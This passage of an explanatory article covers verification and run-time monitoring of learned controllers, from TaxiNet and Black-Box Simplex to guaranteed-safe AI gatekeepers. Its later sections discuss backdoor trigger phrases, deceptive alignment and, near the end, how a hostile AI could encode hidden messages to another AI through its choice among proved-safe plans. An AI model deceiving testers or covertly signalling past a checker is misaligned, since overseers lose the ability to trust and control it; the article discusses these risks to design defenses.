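| Right | 10.7 | 37.7 | 51.6 |

These rates and a simple model of the aircraft's motion form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Suppose the aircraft is in the rightmost band and pointing straight ahead. The network wrongly places it on the centerline 24 percent of the time and mistakes a straight heading for a left one 30.4 percent of the time. If both errors occur, the controller steers right and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The model treats the two errors as independent, so the probability of both occurring is 0.24 × 0.304, or about 7 percent.

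PRISM, a program that analyzes such chains, adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that end off the taxiway, more than 8 meters from the centerline. For an aircraft that starts on the centerline and points straight ahead, the published rates give a probability of about 0.9 percent that it leaves the taxiway within three control steps. That is far too high for a real aircraft, but a developer or regulator can compare it with a target.

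Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard, which rejects an image if the activity inside the network matches patterns that accompanied large errors in earlier tests. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejected 18 percent of the images. With the guard, the probability of leaving the taxiway within three steps falls to about 0.4 percent.

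These probabilities depend on the 11,108 images, which Păsăreanu and colleagues assume are representative of what the camera will see, and on conditions not changing over time. The Markov chain also draws the error at each step independently of the one before. That independence seems doubtful given what Fremont and colleagues found, because a shadow that causes an error in one picture will probably still be there in the next. Such errors could push the aircraft in the same direction several times in a row, and a second picture would often fail the guard for the same reason as the first.

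Another way to keep images out of the analysis is to work backwards from the requirement. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses TaxiNet to show how to derive assumptions about the network's outputs under which the aircraft is safe. These assumptions specify what perception must do in terms of position and heading, but engineers still need evidence that the network meets them on real images.

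### What Assured Autonomy delivered

The first phase of the program ended with tests on real vehicles. DARPA describes exercises with a small Boeing test aircraft, in which the assurance software detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered around it. The software also detected when the camera feed was noisy or blocked, and stopped the aircraft until the aircraft could safely continue. HRL's ground vehicle used a verified method to separate ground from obstacles in laser-scanner data. Neema, the program's manager, said important work remained before any of this was ready for real-world use.

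DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), the call for proposals for the successor to Assured Autonomy, lists three results of the earlier program: tools that explore a vehicle's behavior by proof and simulation, monitors with recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases. It also describes two limits. Engineers could now find defects in a learned component faster, but they could repair them only by retraining, which might not remove them. And although monitoring and recovery kept the vehicle safe, a brittle network would trigger the recovery so often that the vehicle could not complete its mission. For example, an aircraft might never reach the gate if it stopped whenever a shadow crossed the image.

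### ANSR and the underspecified task

DARPA based ANSR on the hypothesis that learned components are brittle because they cannot take in background knowledge and because they treat data as unrelated observations even when the data have a common cause. TaxiNet fits this description. It could not use the fact that an aircraft casts a shadow, or that an aircraft taxiing at 5 meters per second does not jump 3 meters sideways between two pictures.

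DARPA proposed to add such knowledge in symbolic form, as equations, rules or small programs. It sketched a training procedure that alternates between fitting a neural network to the data and searching for a combination of symbolic parts that reproduces the same data. When the system is in use, its answer has to agree with both. Engineers could then check the symbolic part against a specification. The call presents this procedure only as an illustration and leaves the architecture to the applicants.

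The call defines a trustworthy system as one that is robust to changes in its surroundings and to deliberate attack, has an assurance framework that combines different kinds of evidence about its safety and risks, and behaves predictably "with respect to some specification and models of 'fitness.'" The numerical targets included a tenfold improvement over existing baselines and a performance drop of less than 5 percent when testers changed the scene, for example by altering how people and vehicles moved.

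This call already contains the phrase "underspecified task", which Velasquez used in 2023 to explain trust, so DARPA accepted from the start that a fixed specification is not enough. A commander who sends a drone to find out what is happening in a city district cannot say in advance everything that a good answer would contain. DARPA still wanted specifications, but it asked for methods that let them change with the mission. The methods also had to map the "assured region", where engineers can show that a specification holds, and to estimate the risk outside it and report that risk to the operators.

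DARPA selected eight organizations to develop algorithms, including Carnegie Mellon, Monash University in Australia and the University of California, Los Angeles. Four of the eight (SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins Aerospace) also worked on assurance. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory tested the results. Under the call, this testing included attacking the teams' assurance claims.

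For the early tests, Systems & Technology Research and Microsoft built a simulator that sends a small drone to look for particular vehicles. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch et al., 2024) describes more than 9,000 variations of its scenarios, with snow, fog, wind and different flight paths. A mission might ask for a red sedan with a garage to its right, and the simulator defines "right of" by the angle from the car to the garage. Each mission also sets keep-out zones, some of which apply only during certain periods. Checking that the drone stays out of these zones is as easy as checking the 30 meters between the two aircraft in formation, but whether it has found the right sedan depends on perception.

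### One ANSR system, step by step

Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *NEUSIS*, describe Monash's system for these missions. It works in three stages.

The first stage identifies objects in camera images and locates them. A language model writes a short program that calls separate vision tools to find a car, trace its outline, classify its color and type, and follow it from one image to the next. A depth sensor then supplies the car's position in three dimensions.

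The second stage keeps a map of objects and their estimated locations. Cai and colleagues call this map a world model, but it does not predict the effects of the drone's actions. Symbolic rules reject impossible detections, such as a car inside a wall or high above the ground. Repeated sightings of the same car refine the estimates of its position, color and type, and the system reports a match only when its confidence passes a threshold.

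The third stage plans the flight. An optimization program selects which areas to search, in what order and for how long, based on the probability that each contains a target. A standard path-finding algorithm then plots a route around obstacles and keep-out zones, and a simpler routine guides the drone's sweep of each area once it arrives.

In a simulated neighborhood of 500 by 500 meters, with five minutes per mission, NEUSIS found 61.8 percent of its targets. A baseline that combined an existing object detector with an existing route planner found 29.6 percent. Without the map of beliefs, NEUSIS found 40.3 percent, so the symbolic middle stage contributed a good deal. The success rate overstates the baseline's performance because it ignores the baseline's many false reports. On a score that penalizes false reports, NEUSIS reached 52 out of 100 at the end of the mission and the baseline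 reached 4.

These results concern performance. Cai and colleagues prove no safety property, although the design would make some proofs easier. An engineer could check that a planned route avoids every keep-out zone without analyzing a neural network, because the route and the zones are explicit shapes on a map. Such a proof would depend on the accuracy of the map and of the drone's estimate of its position. In the tests, the simulator supplied a correct map of buildings, trees and roads, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that NEUSIS relies on accurate positions and has flown only in simulation.

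ANSR was to end with live exercises at military facilities. Under the call, the program was to run for 48 months from January 2023, until around January 2027. No final results appear to be public yet.

DARPA has meanwhile started to fund related work under another name. *CLARA* describes a program, open to proposals from February 2026, that tightly combines machine learning with automated reasoning. In the agency's view, the common industry practice of attaching a reasoning component to a large language model gives only weak assurance. The program's manager, Grosof (2026), presented it in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* as exploratory basic research to build new foundations for high assurance. An amendment by DARPA (2026) set the expected start for June 22.

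CLARA's possible uses go well beyond vehicles and include logistics, wargaming, medicine and law. Its solicitation also defines assurance differently, as people's ability to verify and understand a system's results through automated logical proofs (quoted in an applicant's question in DARPA, 2026). Such a proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. If a neural network supplies one of those premises, such as that the vehicle ahead is a red sedan, the conclusion is only as reliable as the network's classification.

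## The case for checking an unproved controller while it runs

Advocates of run time assurance prove only that a simpler mechanism between the neural network and the vehicle works, not that the network is reliable. The mechanism lets a command through if the vehicle will still have a safe way out afterwards, and otherwise changes or replaces the command.

The proof covers every command the controller could issue, so it does not get harder as the controller gets more capable. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the controller without a new safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users submit code to drive a group of small robots. Verifying every program would take the staff far too long, so they treat each one as a black box and use a filter to adjust any command that would lead to a collision.

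### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at its top speed of 10 meters per second, and its brakes can take off 5 meters per second every second. It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 meters to stop. As with the two aircraft, the constraint set includes states that lead to a certain crash, such as a robot 4 meters away at full speed. The safe set contains only the states in which the distance to the wall, d, is at least the stopping distance at the current speed, v:

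d ≥ v²/10.

This set is forward invariant under full braking, meaning a robot that starts in the set and brakes fully never leaves it. In the tightest case, the robot starts 10 meters from the wall at 10 meters per second. After one second of braking, it has covered 7.5 meters and slowed to 5 meters per second. It has 2.5 meters left and needs 5²/10 = 2.5 meters to stop. The two distances shrink at the same rate, so the robot stops just at the wall.

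A digital monitor makes decisions at intervals, say every 0.1 seconds, and the robot may travel a meter between them. The monitor must therefore brake if the robot is less than 11 meters from the wall, and forward invariance then keeps the robot in the safe set. At 11 meters or more, even the worst command from the main controller leaves the robot at least 10 meters from the wall, where it can still stop. (At lower speeds, the monitor must also allow for the robot speeding up between decisions.) This argument holds however the main controller works.

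### Switching to a backup or adjusting the command

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, intervenes by switching controllers. An advanced controller runs the system in normal conditions, and a decision module switches to a simpler baseline controller when the system is about to leave the safe region (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*). Engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller beforehand, but not the advanced controller.

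Phan and colleagues applied the idea to a small rover that has to visit a series of targets without running out of power. The decision module sends the rover back to the last charging station when the battery may hold too little for one more step and the return trip. Its estimate includes the most energy the controller could waste during that step, plus the energy needed to retrace the step, turn around and backtrack along the path already driven. In a simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 percent of its charge left and reached the station with 0.07 percent. Engineers usually use Simplex for steering and braking, but here it protects a mission plan.

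Abrupt switching can wear out equipment and jolt passengers. An active set invariance filter instead changes the command as little as safety allows. It uses the margin h = d − v²/10, which is the distance the robot has to spare. A designer might require that the margin shrink by no more than 1 meter per second for each meter still left. If a is the robot's acceleration, the margin changes at the rate −v(1 + a/5), so the rule is

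−v(1 + a/5) ≥ −h.

For a robot at 10 meters per second, this gives:

| Distance to the wall | Margin | Least braking the filter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m | None |
| 15 m | 5 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² (full braking) |

The permitted loss falls to zero along with the margin, so the margin never becomes negative. If the main controller is already braking hard enough, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise, it solves a small optimization problem to find the acceptable command closest to the one the controller issued. In simulations by Hobbs and colleagues, such filters were slightly more cautious than Simplex. The designer can make them intervene later and more sharply by allowing the margin to shrink faster.

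The robot's safe set has a simple formula, but most vehicles' safe sets do not. For those vehicles, the computer can simulate a backup maneuver from the current state and check that it ends somewhere safe. A filter must also compute how small changes in the current state would alter that maneuver. Together, these calculations require solving n + n² equations at every step for a model with n variables. An F-16 model with 16 variables requires 272, which may be too many for aircraft computers to solve in time.

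Another method takes less computation. It mixes the two controllers' commands, giving the backup's command a weight of μ and the other's a weight of 1 − μ. In an earlier version, designers tuned by hand how μ rises near the boundary, and in simulations the vehicle oscillated there because the two controllers worked against each other. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the smallest μ that keeps the system safe, and with it the oscillations disappeared. DARPA and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the work.

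### The F-16 and the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a Simplex system that relies on simulation. It continually predicts the path the jet would take during a recovery and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

In the May 2016 incident, an F-16 student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, was calling "two recover" for the third time when Auto GCAS took over. It recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller was human, and Auto GCAS needed no model of the student's behavior. This is direct evidence that a monitor can protect an aircraft from a controller that nobody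 has proved anything about, although an unconscious pilot does nothing to make the monitor's job harder.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. Pilots can switch the system off. It does not activate during landing or aerial refueling, when the jet is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it needs has failed. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn it off after a single false activation. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The protection has deliberate gaps and starts late because pilots might have switched off a more cautious system.

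### Learned controllers in flight

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight-control software. AI agents from a DARPA program flew it in December 2022, and the program culminated in a dogfight between an AI-controlled jet and a human pilot in September 2023.

The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the jet and hands it to a human safety pilot. The school left this system unchanged when it installed the machine-learning agents, which its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called "completely unproven robots". According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), engineers can fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly it again within hours. Advocates of run time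 assurance promise this kind of quick revision, since a new controller does not need a new safety case.

Safety pilots were still the final safeguard. Edwards Air Force Base reports that they could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. In later tests, the X-62A carried out 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, DefenseScoop reported. These flights show that the Air Force trusts run-time protection enough to let learned controllers fly a fighter, but not how that protection would perform with nobody on board.

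Guardrails, a newer system on the same aircraft, comes with a mathematical guarantee. It gradually blends a backup maneuver, such as a return to level flight, into the pilot's commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests run with the school, in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g-forces and altitude and to leave a permitted area. The tests covered 14 scenarios in five flights, and Guardrails enforced the limits every time. A pilot who wants to break the limits is a harder test than an unconscious one, and probably harder than an AI agent that is trying to win a dogfight.

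But a human was again the controller in these flights. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) gives the mathematics of the guarantee and tests a related system with a neural network controlling the aircraft, but only on a simulated X-62A. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a planned formation flight in which a neural network would control the wingman, with a safety pilot ready to take over at any time.

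### Black-Box Simplex

Classic Simplex needs a baseline controller that engineers have proved safe, but there is no direct way to build one for vehicles with complicated dynamics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design in which both controllers can be wrong and only the decision module has to be correct. The National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the work.

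The decision module always keeps a stored plan, which is a sequence of commands. Each control step then proceeds as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller adds further commands to make a complete plan.
3. The decision module checks whether the new plan is permanently safe. This means that the system meets its constraints throughout the plan, and forever afterwards if it keeps repeating the last command. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the stored plan stays.
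4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list, unless it is the only command left.

Suppose the robot is 11.5 meters from the wall at full speed. The module accepts the plan "drive on for one step, then brake and stay put" as permanently safe, because the robot will begin to brake at 10.5 meters and needs only 10 to stop. One step later, the advanced controller again proposes to drive on, but that would leave only 9.5 meters for braking. The module rejects the new plan, and the robot carries out the rest of the old one, braking to a stop half a meter from the wall.

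Under the safety theorem, the system will always meet its constraints, whatever the two controllers do, if it starts with a permanently safe plan and the decision module accepts only permanently safe plans.

The proof is by induction. The stored plan is permanently safe at the start. Suppose it is permanently safe at the beginning of some step. The module either accepts a new plan, which must be permanently safe because the module accepts no others, or rejects it and keeps the old one. In both cases, after the system carries out the plan's first command, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the state the system has reached. The next step therefore also begins with a permanently safe plan, and so does every step after it.

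A module that rejects every new plan also satisfies the safety theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a separate transparency theorem, which gives conditions under which the system always carries out the advanced controller's commands. Each command must leave the system in a state from which a permanently safe plan exists. The baseline controller must find such a plan whenever one begins with the proposed command, and the module must accept every permanently safe plan. Few real controllers will meet these conditions perfectly. When they fall short, the system stays safe but may perform badly. DARPA had the same complaint about brittle networks that constantly trigger a recovery.

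### Fifteen aircraft and half a foot

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s that start evenly spaced around a circle and fly towards its center at 807 feet per second. The advanced controller sends each aircraft straight across, so they would all collide at the center. For the baseline controller, the team used the ACAS Xu networks, which Bak and Tran later found unsafe even with one intruder. Each aircraft ran the networks against every other aircraft and followed the advisory for the closest one. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the usual threshold for a near collision.

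| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent them all on long detours. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly much closer to their intended routes. In a case with seven aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 277 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex prevented collisions at distance limits of 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet, and changing the limit required no retraining.

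The 15-aircraft case has 240 state variables, and Mehmood and colleagues doubt that existing reachability tools could handle that many. The decision module avoids the problem because it checks only one plan at a time, from the current state. The aircraft ended up circling the center as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

The closest approach was only half a foot above the limit. That margin is enough in a simulation where the module's model and the simulated aircraft are identical, but a gust of wind could erase it. In another experiment, the team accounted for sensor errors and disturbances, using seven simple robots that move according to linear equations, and each check took about 2 milliseconds. They consider such calculations currently intractable for large nonlinear systems such as the group of F-16s. A practical version would need a wide safety buffer,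 and engineers would have to justify its size.

### The premises

All these guarantees hold only if the monitor can observe the system's state, its model is adequate, its checks finish in time, and there is a plan that stays safe forever.

The monitor needs accurate data on the vehicle's position and motion. The designers of Auto GCAS worried that a faulty navigation unit could make the jet roll upside down and pull into the ground, so the system checks its own inputs for failures. The problem is even bigger in a system like TaxiNet, where the unproved network estimates the position. A monitor that used the same estimate would share its errors, so the monitor needs an independent sensor.

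A monitor that works exactly as designed can still fail if its model is inadequate. If the model overstates the braking rate, as in the two-aircraft example, the monitor intervenes too late. Phan and colleagues assume that their rover can stop instantly and that obstacles never move. After the first AI flights of the X-62A, DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but some expected differences from the simulations. Engineers can allow for such differences with a sound overapproximation, but the monitor then intervenes earlier.

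Late checks are less dangerous in Black-Box Simplex than in other designs because the stored plan is always available, but they still reduce performance. In the aircraft study, the system selected a new command every two seconds, and a laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If the laptop had to simulate 15 aircraft in turn, it could look only about seven seconds ahead before the next command was due. A real system would probably need several processors. Mehmood and colleagues also suggest running the unproved controllers on separate hardware so that they cannot crash the decision module.

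The fourth premise is easy to meet for vehicles that can stop, such as a car that can pull over or a drone that can land. Fixed-wing aircraft have to keep moving, so the F-16s in the study began with a plan to fly in circles that never intersect, which works until they run out of fuel. The module also accepted a plan if it ended with the aircraft flying nearly level and the distance between every pair growing for several seconds, because two aircraft that are moving apart will never approach each other again if both stay on straight paths. This argument applies only to the aircraft in the model, and another one could still cross their path.

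The monitor itself also needs verification, a problem Hobbs and colleagues sum up as "who checks the checker?" They suggest keeping the monitor simple enough for conventional proof and testing. They advise against run time assurance where a simple controller would do the job, because the extra parts can fail or give attackers a way in. They also don't consider run time assurance a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

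### Adoption by guaranteed-safe AI

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI cite Black-Box Simplex as a possible design for their systems. A highly capable AI system would replace the advanced controller, and a trusted component called a gatekeeper would let each output take effect only if a check or proof succeeded. The gatekeeper would look perhaps two steps ahead and check that the backup controller could still return the system to safety, so it would not have to prove that the AI system will behave safely forever. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless a new verification has succeeded.

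Looking only a short way ahead makes the proof easier, but someone still has to specify which states are safe, because a state counts as recoverable only if the backup can reach a safe state from it. The backup also needs a safe action to take once it has control. An aircraft can level off or circle, but the equivalent for a software agent is much less clear.

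## The case for guaranteed-safe AI

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI concede that safe states are hard to specify for a software agent. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers of dangerous systems should have to specify them anyway. They argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, a developer should have to demonstrate safety before deployment, as the makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices already do. They doubt that tests alone can ever demonstrate safety.

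### What tests leave open

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio considers current safety evaluations useful but insufficient, because a bad result proves that a system is dangerous, while a good result is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

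Engineers can use test results to estimate a limit on how often a system fails. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about three times per million miles. But this holds only if future driving conditions resemble those in the test. Human drivers might, for example, get used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

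Even a very large sample of tests can miss some failures. A system might misbehave only when it receives a secret trigger phrase. If the phrase has 20 lowercase letters, there are about 2 × 10^28 possibilities, so random tests will almost never hit it, and whoever planted it can use cryptography to make it hard to find by other methods. Users or other AI systems may also search for dangerous inputs more skillfully than the testers did. A capable system might even recognize a test and behave well until deployment, which Dalrymple and colleagues call deceptive alignment.

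Engineers can strengthen the evidence with redundancy. If two detectors each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 times, and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million times. But fog could blind both detectors at once, so their failures may not be independent. Guaranteed-safe AI requires developers to write such assumptions into an explicit world model, where other people can examine them.

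Dalrymple and colleagues support their case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. This history is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers also rely on generous safety margins and because an AI system, unlike a bridge, might act to evade inspection.

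### The definition

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by one or more world models, one or more safety specifications and a verifier. It must meet three conditions:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. This can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that is certain to converge on the right answer with enough computation.
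3. The world model covers all future effects of the system and its surroundings that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it overapproximates them.

The condition on the world model is the hardest to meet. A world model for an aircraft can leave out the stock market, but it is hard to say what a world model for a system that advises a government could leave out.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. Second, every other approach to safety also relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. Third, an AI system can take over only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so a world in which AI is that dangerous must be predictable enough to model. This last reply seems the weakest,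 because a hostile system has to predict only the effects of the plan it chooses, while a safety model has to include every harmful plan it might choose.

An explicit model and specification would also let outsiders, such as a regulator or a foreign government, dispute the assumptions and run the checker themselves, without having to trust the developer. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which states could ratify partly because each could verify what the others were doing. They also expect costs to fall over time, because developers could reuse much of a good specification and verification method, whereas they have to repeat thorough testing for each new system.

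### Three scales

World models, specifications and verifiers can each be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgments by a pool of people | Improvised tests |
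| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardized tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Randomized tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Logic at the top level, with neural networks that recognize human concepts | Automated search for failures, based on outputs alone |
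| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI writes and people audit | Automated search that also looks inside the system |
| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
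| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees, because they establish something about the system's safety by the time they stop. Suppose a system reads a six-digit code, and some of the million codes may cause a failure. A level-7 method starts with the suspicious codes and would eventually check them all, but after an hour its user doesn't know how much is left to check. A level-8 method might show that it has covered 99.9 percent of the codes, so a random code has at most a 0.1 percent chance of causing a failure. A level-9 verifier can reason about all the codes at once and may prove that none of them causes a failure. This difference between levels 8 and 9 matters if an adversary chooses the code, because the adversary will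 look for a failure among the 0.1 percent that the level-8 method hasn't covered.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't rate the ACAS Xu proofs on these scales, but their definitions suggest how the proofs would rate. The specification of property 3 is at level 3, since people wrote it by hand for one limited situation. The verifier is at level 9 if Reluplex has no bugs. It is not at level 10 because nobody could read through hours of automated search, but Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, since people need to understand only the short program that checks them. The world model is harder to rate, because the level depends on what the proof is used to show. Property 3 is only about advisories, so it holds however the aircraft move, which formally puts the world model at level 5. If the proof is used as evidence about collisions, the world model is at level 0.

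An aircraft with a proven run-time monitor, such as the X-62A with Guardrails, also has a level-3 specification, because people wrote its few limits by hand. The guarantee is at level 9, but it covers the monitor and the backup maneuver, not whoever is flying. The world model is a set of equations of motion. Dalrymple and colleagues put such handmade models, including those for airplane controllers, at level 4 or 5. That seems too high, because level 4 requires a proof that the model follows from the laws of physics. Level 3 better fits a model that experts have audited and compared with flight data. A system like Auto GCAS, which simulates a recovery path, would have a lower verifier level unless someone proved that its simulation always errs on the safe side.

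Small systems can therefore already score high on verification. The scales don't measure how much a system can do. A level-3 specification that is adequate for an aircraft may be useless for a general agent.

ARIA originally aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4 and safety guarantees at verifier levels 7 to 9. It counted level 7 as a guaranteed-safe method. This agrees with the 2024 definition, which accepts convergence in the long run, but Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a stricter standard for strong guarantees.

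### A plan for the power grid

ARIA's original Safeguarded AI design, since revised, applied the framework to one narrow task at a time. ARIA (2024) described the central component, the gatekeeper, as an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits. One possible task was balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. A much simplified grid shows how a request would pass through the system.

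A grid operator needs a plan for the next hour. Demand will be between 900 and 1,000 megawatts, and wind farms will supply between 100 and 250. Three gas plants can supply up to 300 megawatts each. Each has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing during the hour, independently of the others. A fully charged battery can supply another 300 megawatts for the whole hour.

These statements are the world model. In ARIA's design, AI systems help engineers write it by extracting data from spreadsheets, technical drawings and scientific papers. Teams of people then audit it, so it has to be in a language that people can read and that supports proofs. The audit is essential because the proof assumes that every statement in the model is true.

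The model represents uncertainty about plant failures with probabilities, but uncertainty about demand and wind only with ranges. The plan must work for every value in those ranges. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the second method for human behavior because they doubt anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable.

The specification could limit the probability of a shortage during the hour to 1 in 100,000. If every hour just met this limit, a shortage would occur about once every eleven years. ARIA wanted the people affected by such a system to help decide what risk is acceptable. Its own example specification limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

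An untrusted AI system now has to propose a plan with a proof. It first proposes to run the gas plants, keep 200 megawatts of battery power in reserve and sell the rest. If one plant fails when demand is highest and the wind is weakest, the grid has 600 + 100 + 200 = 900 megawatts for a demand of 1,000. The probability that at least one plant fails may be as high as 3 in 1,000, so no valid proof exists. The checker rejects the plan and can return this case as a counterexample.

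The second plan keeps the full 300 megawatts in reserve. If at most one plant fails, the supply is at least 600 + 100 + 300 = 1,000 megawatts, which covers the highest demand. A shortage therefore requires at least two failures. There are three pairs of plants, and both plants in a pair fail with a probability of at most 1 in a million, so

P(shortage) ≤ 3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 in a million.

The limit is 10 in a million, so the checker accepts the plan.

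Finding such a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, cite a MetaMath proof checker with only 300 lines of code. ARIA wanted engineers to formally verify the checker itself. The checker will reject a false proof even if the AI system is mistaken or deceitful. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a forerunner of ARIA's design, similarly lets highly capable AI affect only how much computation the check requires.

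Dalrymple and colleagues define this arrangement formally. A policy π chooses actions, and a world model m gives a set of possible probability distributions for what happens next. The specification assigns a number φ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to the policy in that model, and the verifier calculates or bounds this number. For the grid, φ could be the lowest probability of getting through the hour without a shortage. The proof shows that φ is at least 0.999997, which exceeds the operator's requirement of 0.99999.

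A gatekeeper that requires proofs will sometimes reject a safe plan because nobody has found a proof that it is safe. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for language models that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permissible one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. For any other policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. Proponents of gatekeepers can accept this, because they need only one useful plan with a proof. But rejecting plans can also be dangerous, because a power grid, for example, still needs some plan for the next hour.

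Once the plan is in effect, a monitor compares incoming data with the model. If demand reaches 1,020 megawatts, or a cold spell shuts down two plants together, the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies. As in run time assurance, a backup policy then takes over, perhaps by disconnecting factories that agreed to this in advance.

Short plans also limit the damage from an imperfect model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a plan with a proof will satisfy its specification for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 1/1,000 and hourly steps, this minimum is about 98 percent after a day but 49 percent after 30 days. An operator who updates the model and requires a new proof every day does not have to rely on the same model for a month.

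The AI system can also submit a controller instead of a plan. ARIA intended to train neural networks to be easy to verify, and to deploy them instead of the powerful general model.

### Messages hidden in a correct plan

The checker shows that a plan is safe in the model, but not why the AI system chose it over other safe ones. Suppose 1,024 plans meet the specification and differ only in details, such as the order of the plants in the list or the last digits of the battery's charging rate. The choice of plan can then convey log₂(1,024) = 10 bits. With a new plan every hour, the system could send 240 bits a day, or about 30 characters of text. A hostile system could use these bits to send instructions to another AI system, even though every plan came with a valid proof.

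Some versions of the design therefore require a proof that the solution is unique, which leaves the AI system nothing to choose. For example, the specification could require the cheapest safe plan and fix the order in which plants are listed and how numbers are rounded, so that all equivalent plans are written identically.

Many real tasks have a large number of substantially different plans that are about equally good. Designers can tighten the specification until few solutions remain, so that the AI system's choice among them carries only a few bits of information. They can also use public random numbers to select among the safe plans. Both methods are harder than a plain safety proof because they require establishing facts about all the plans that the AI system did not propose. Even a unique plan can do harm if the specification leaves something out.

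### Verified AI and provably compliant hardware

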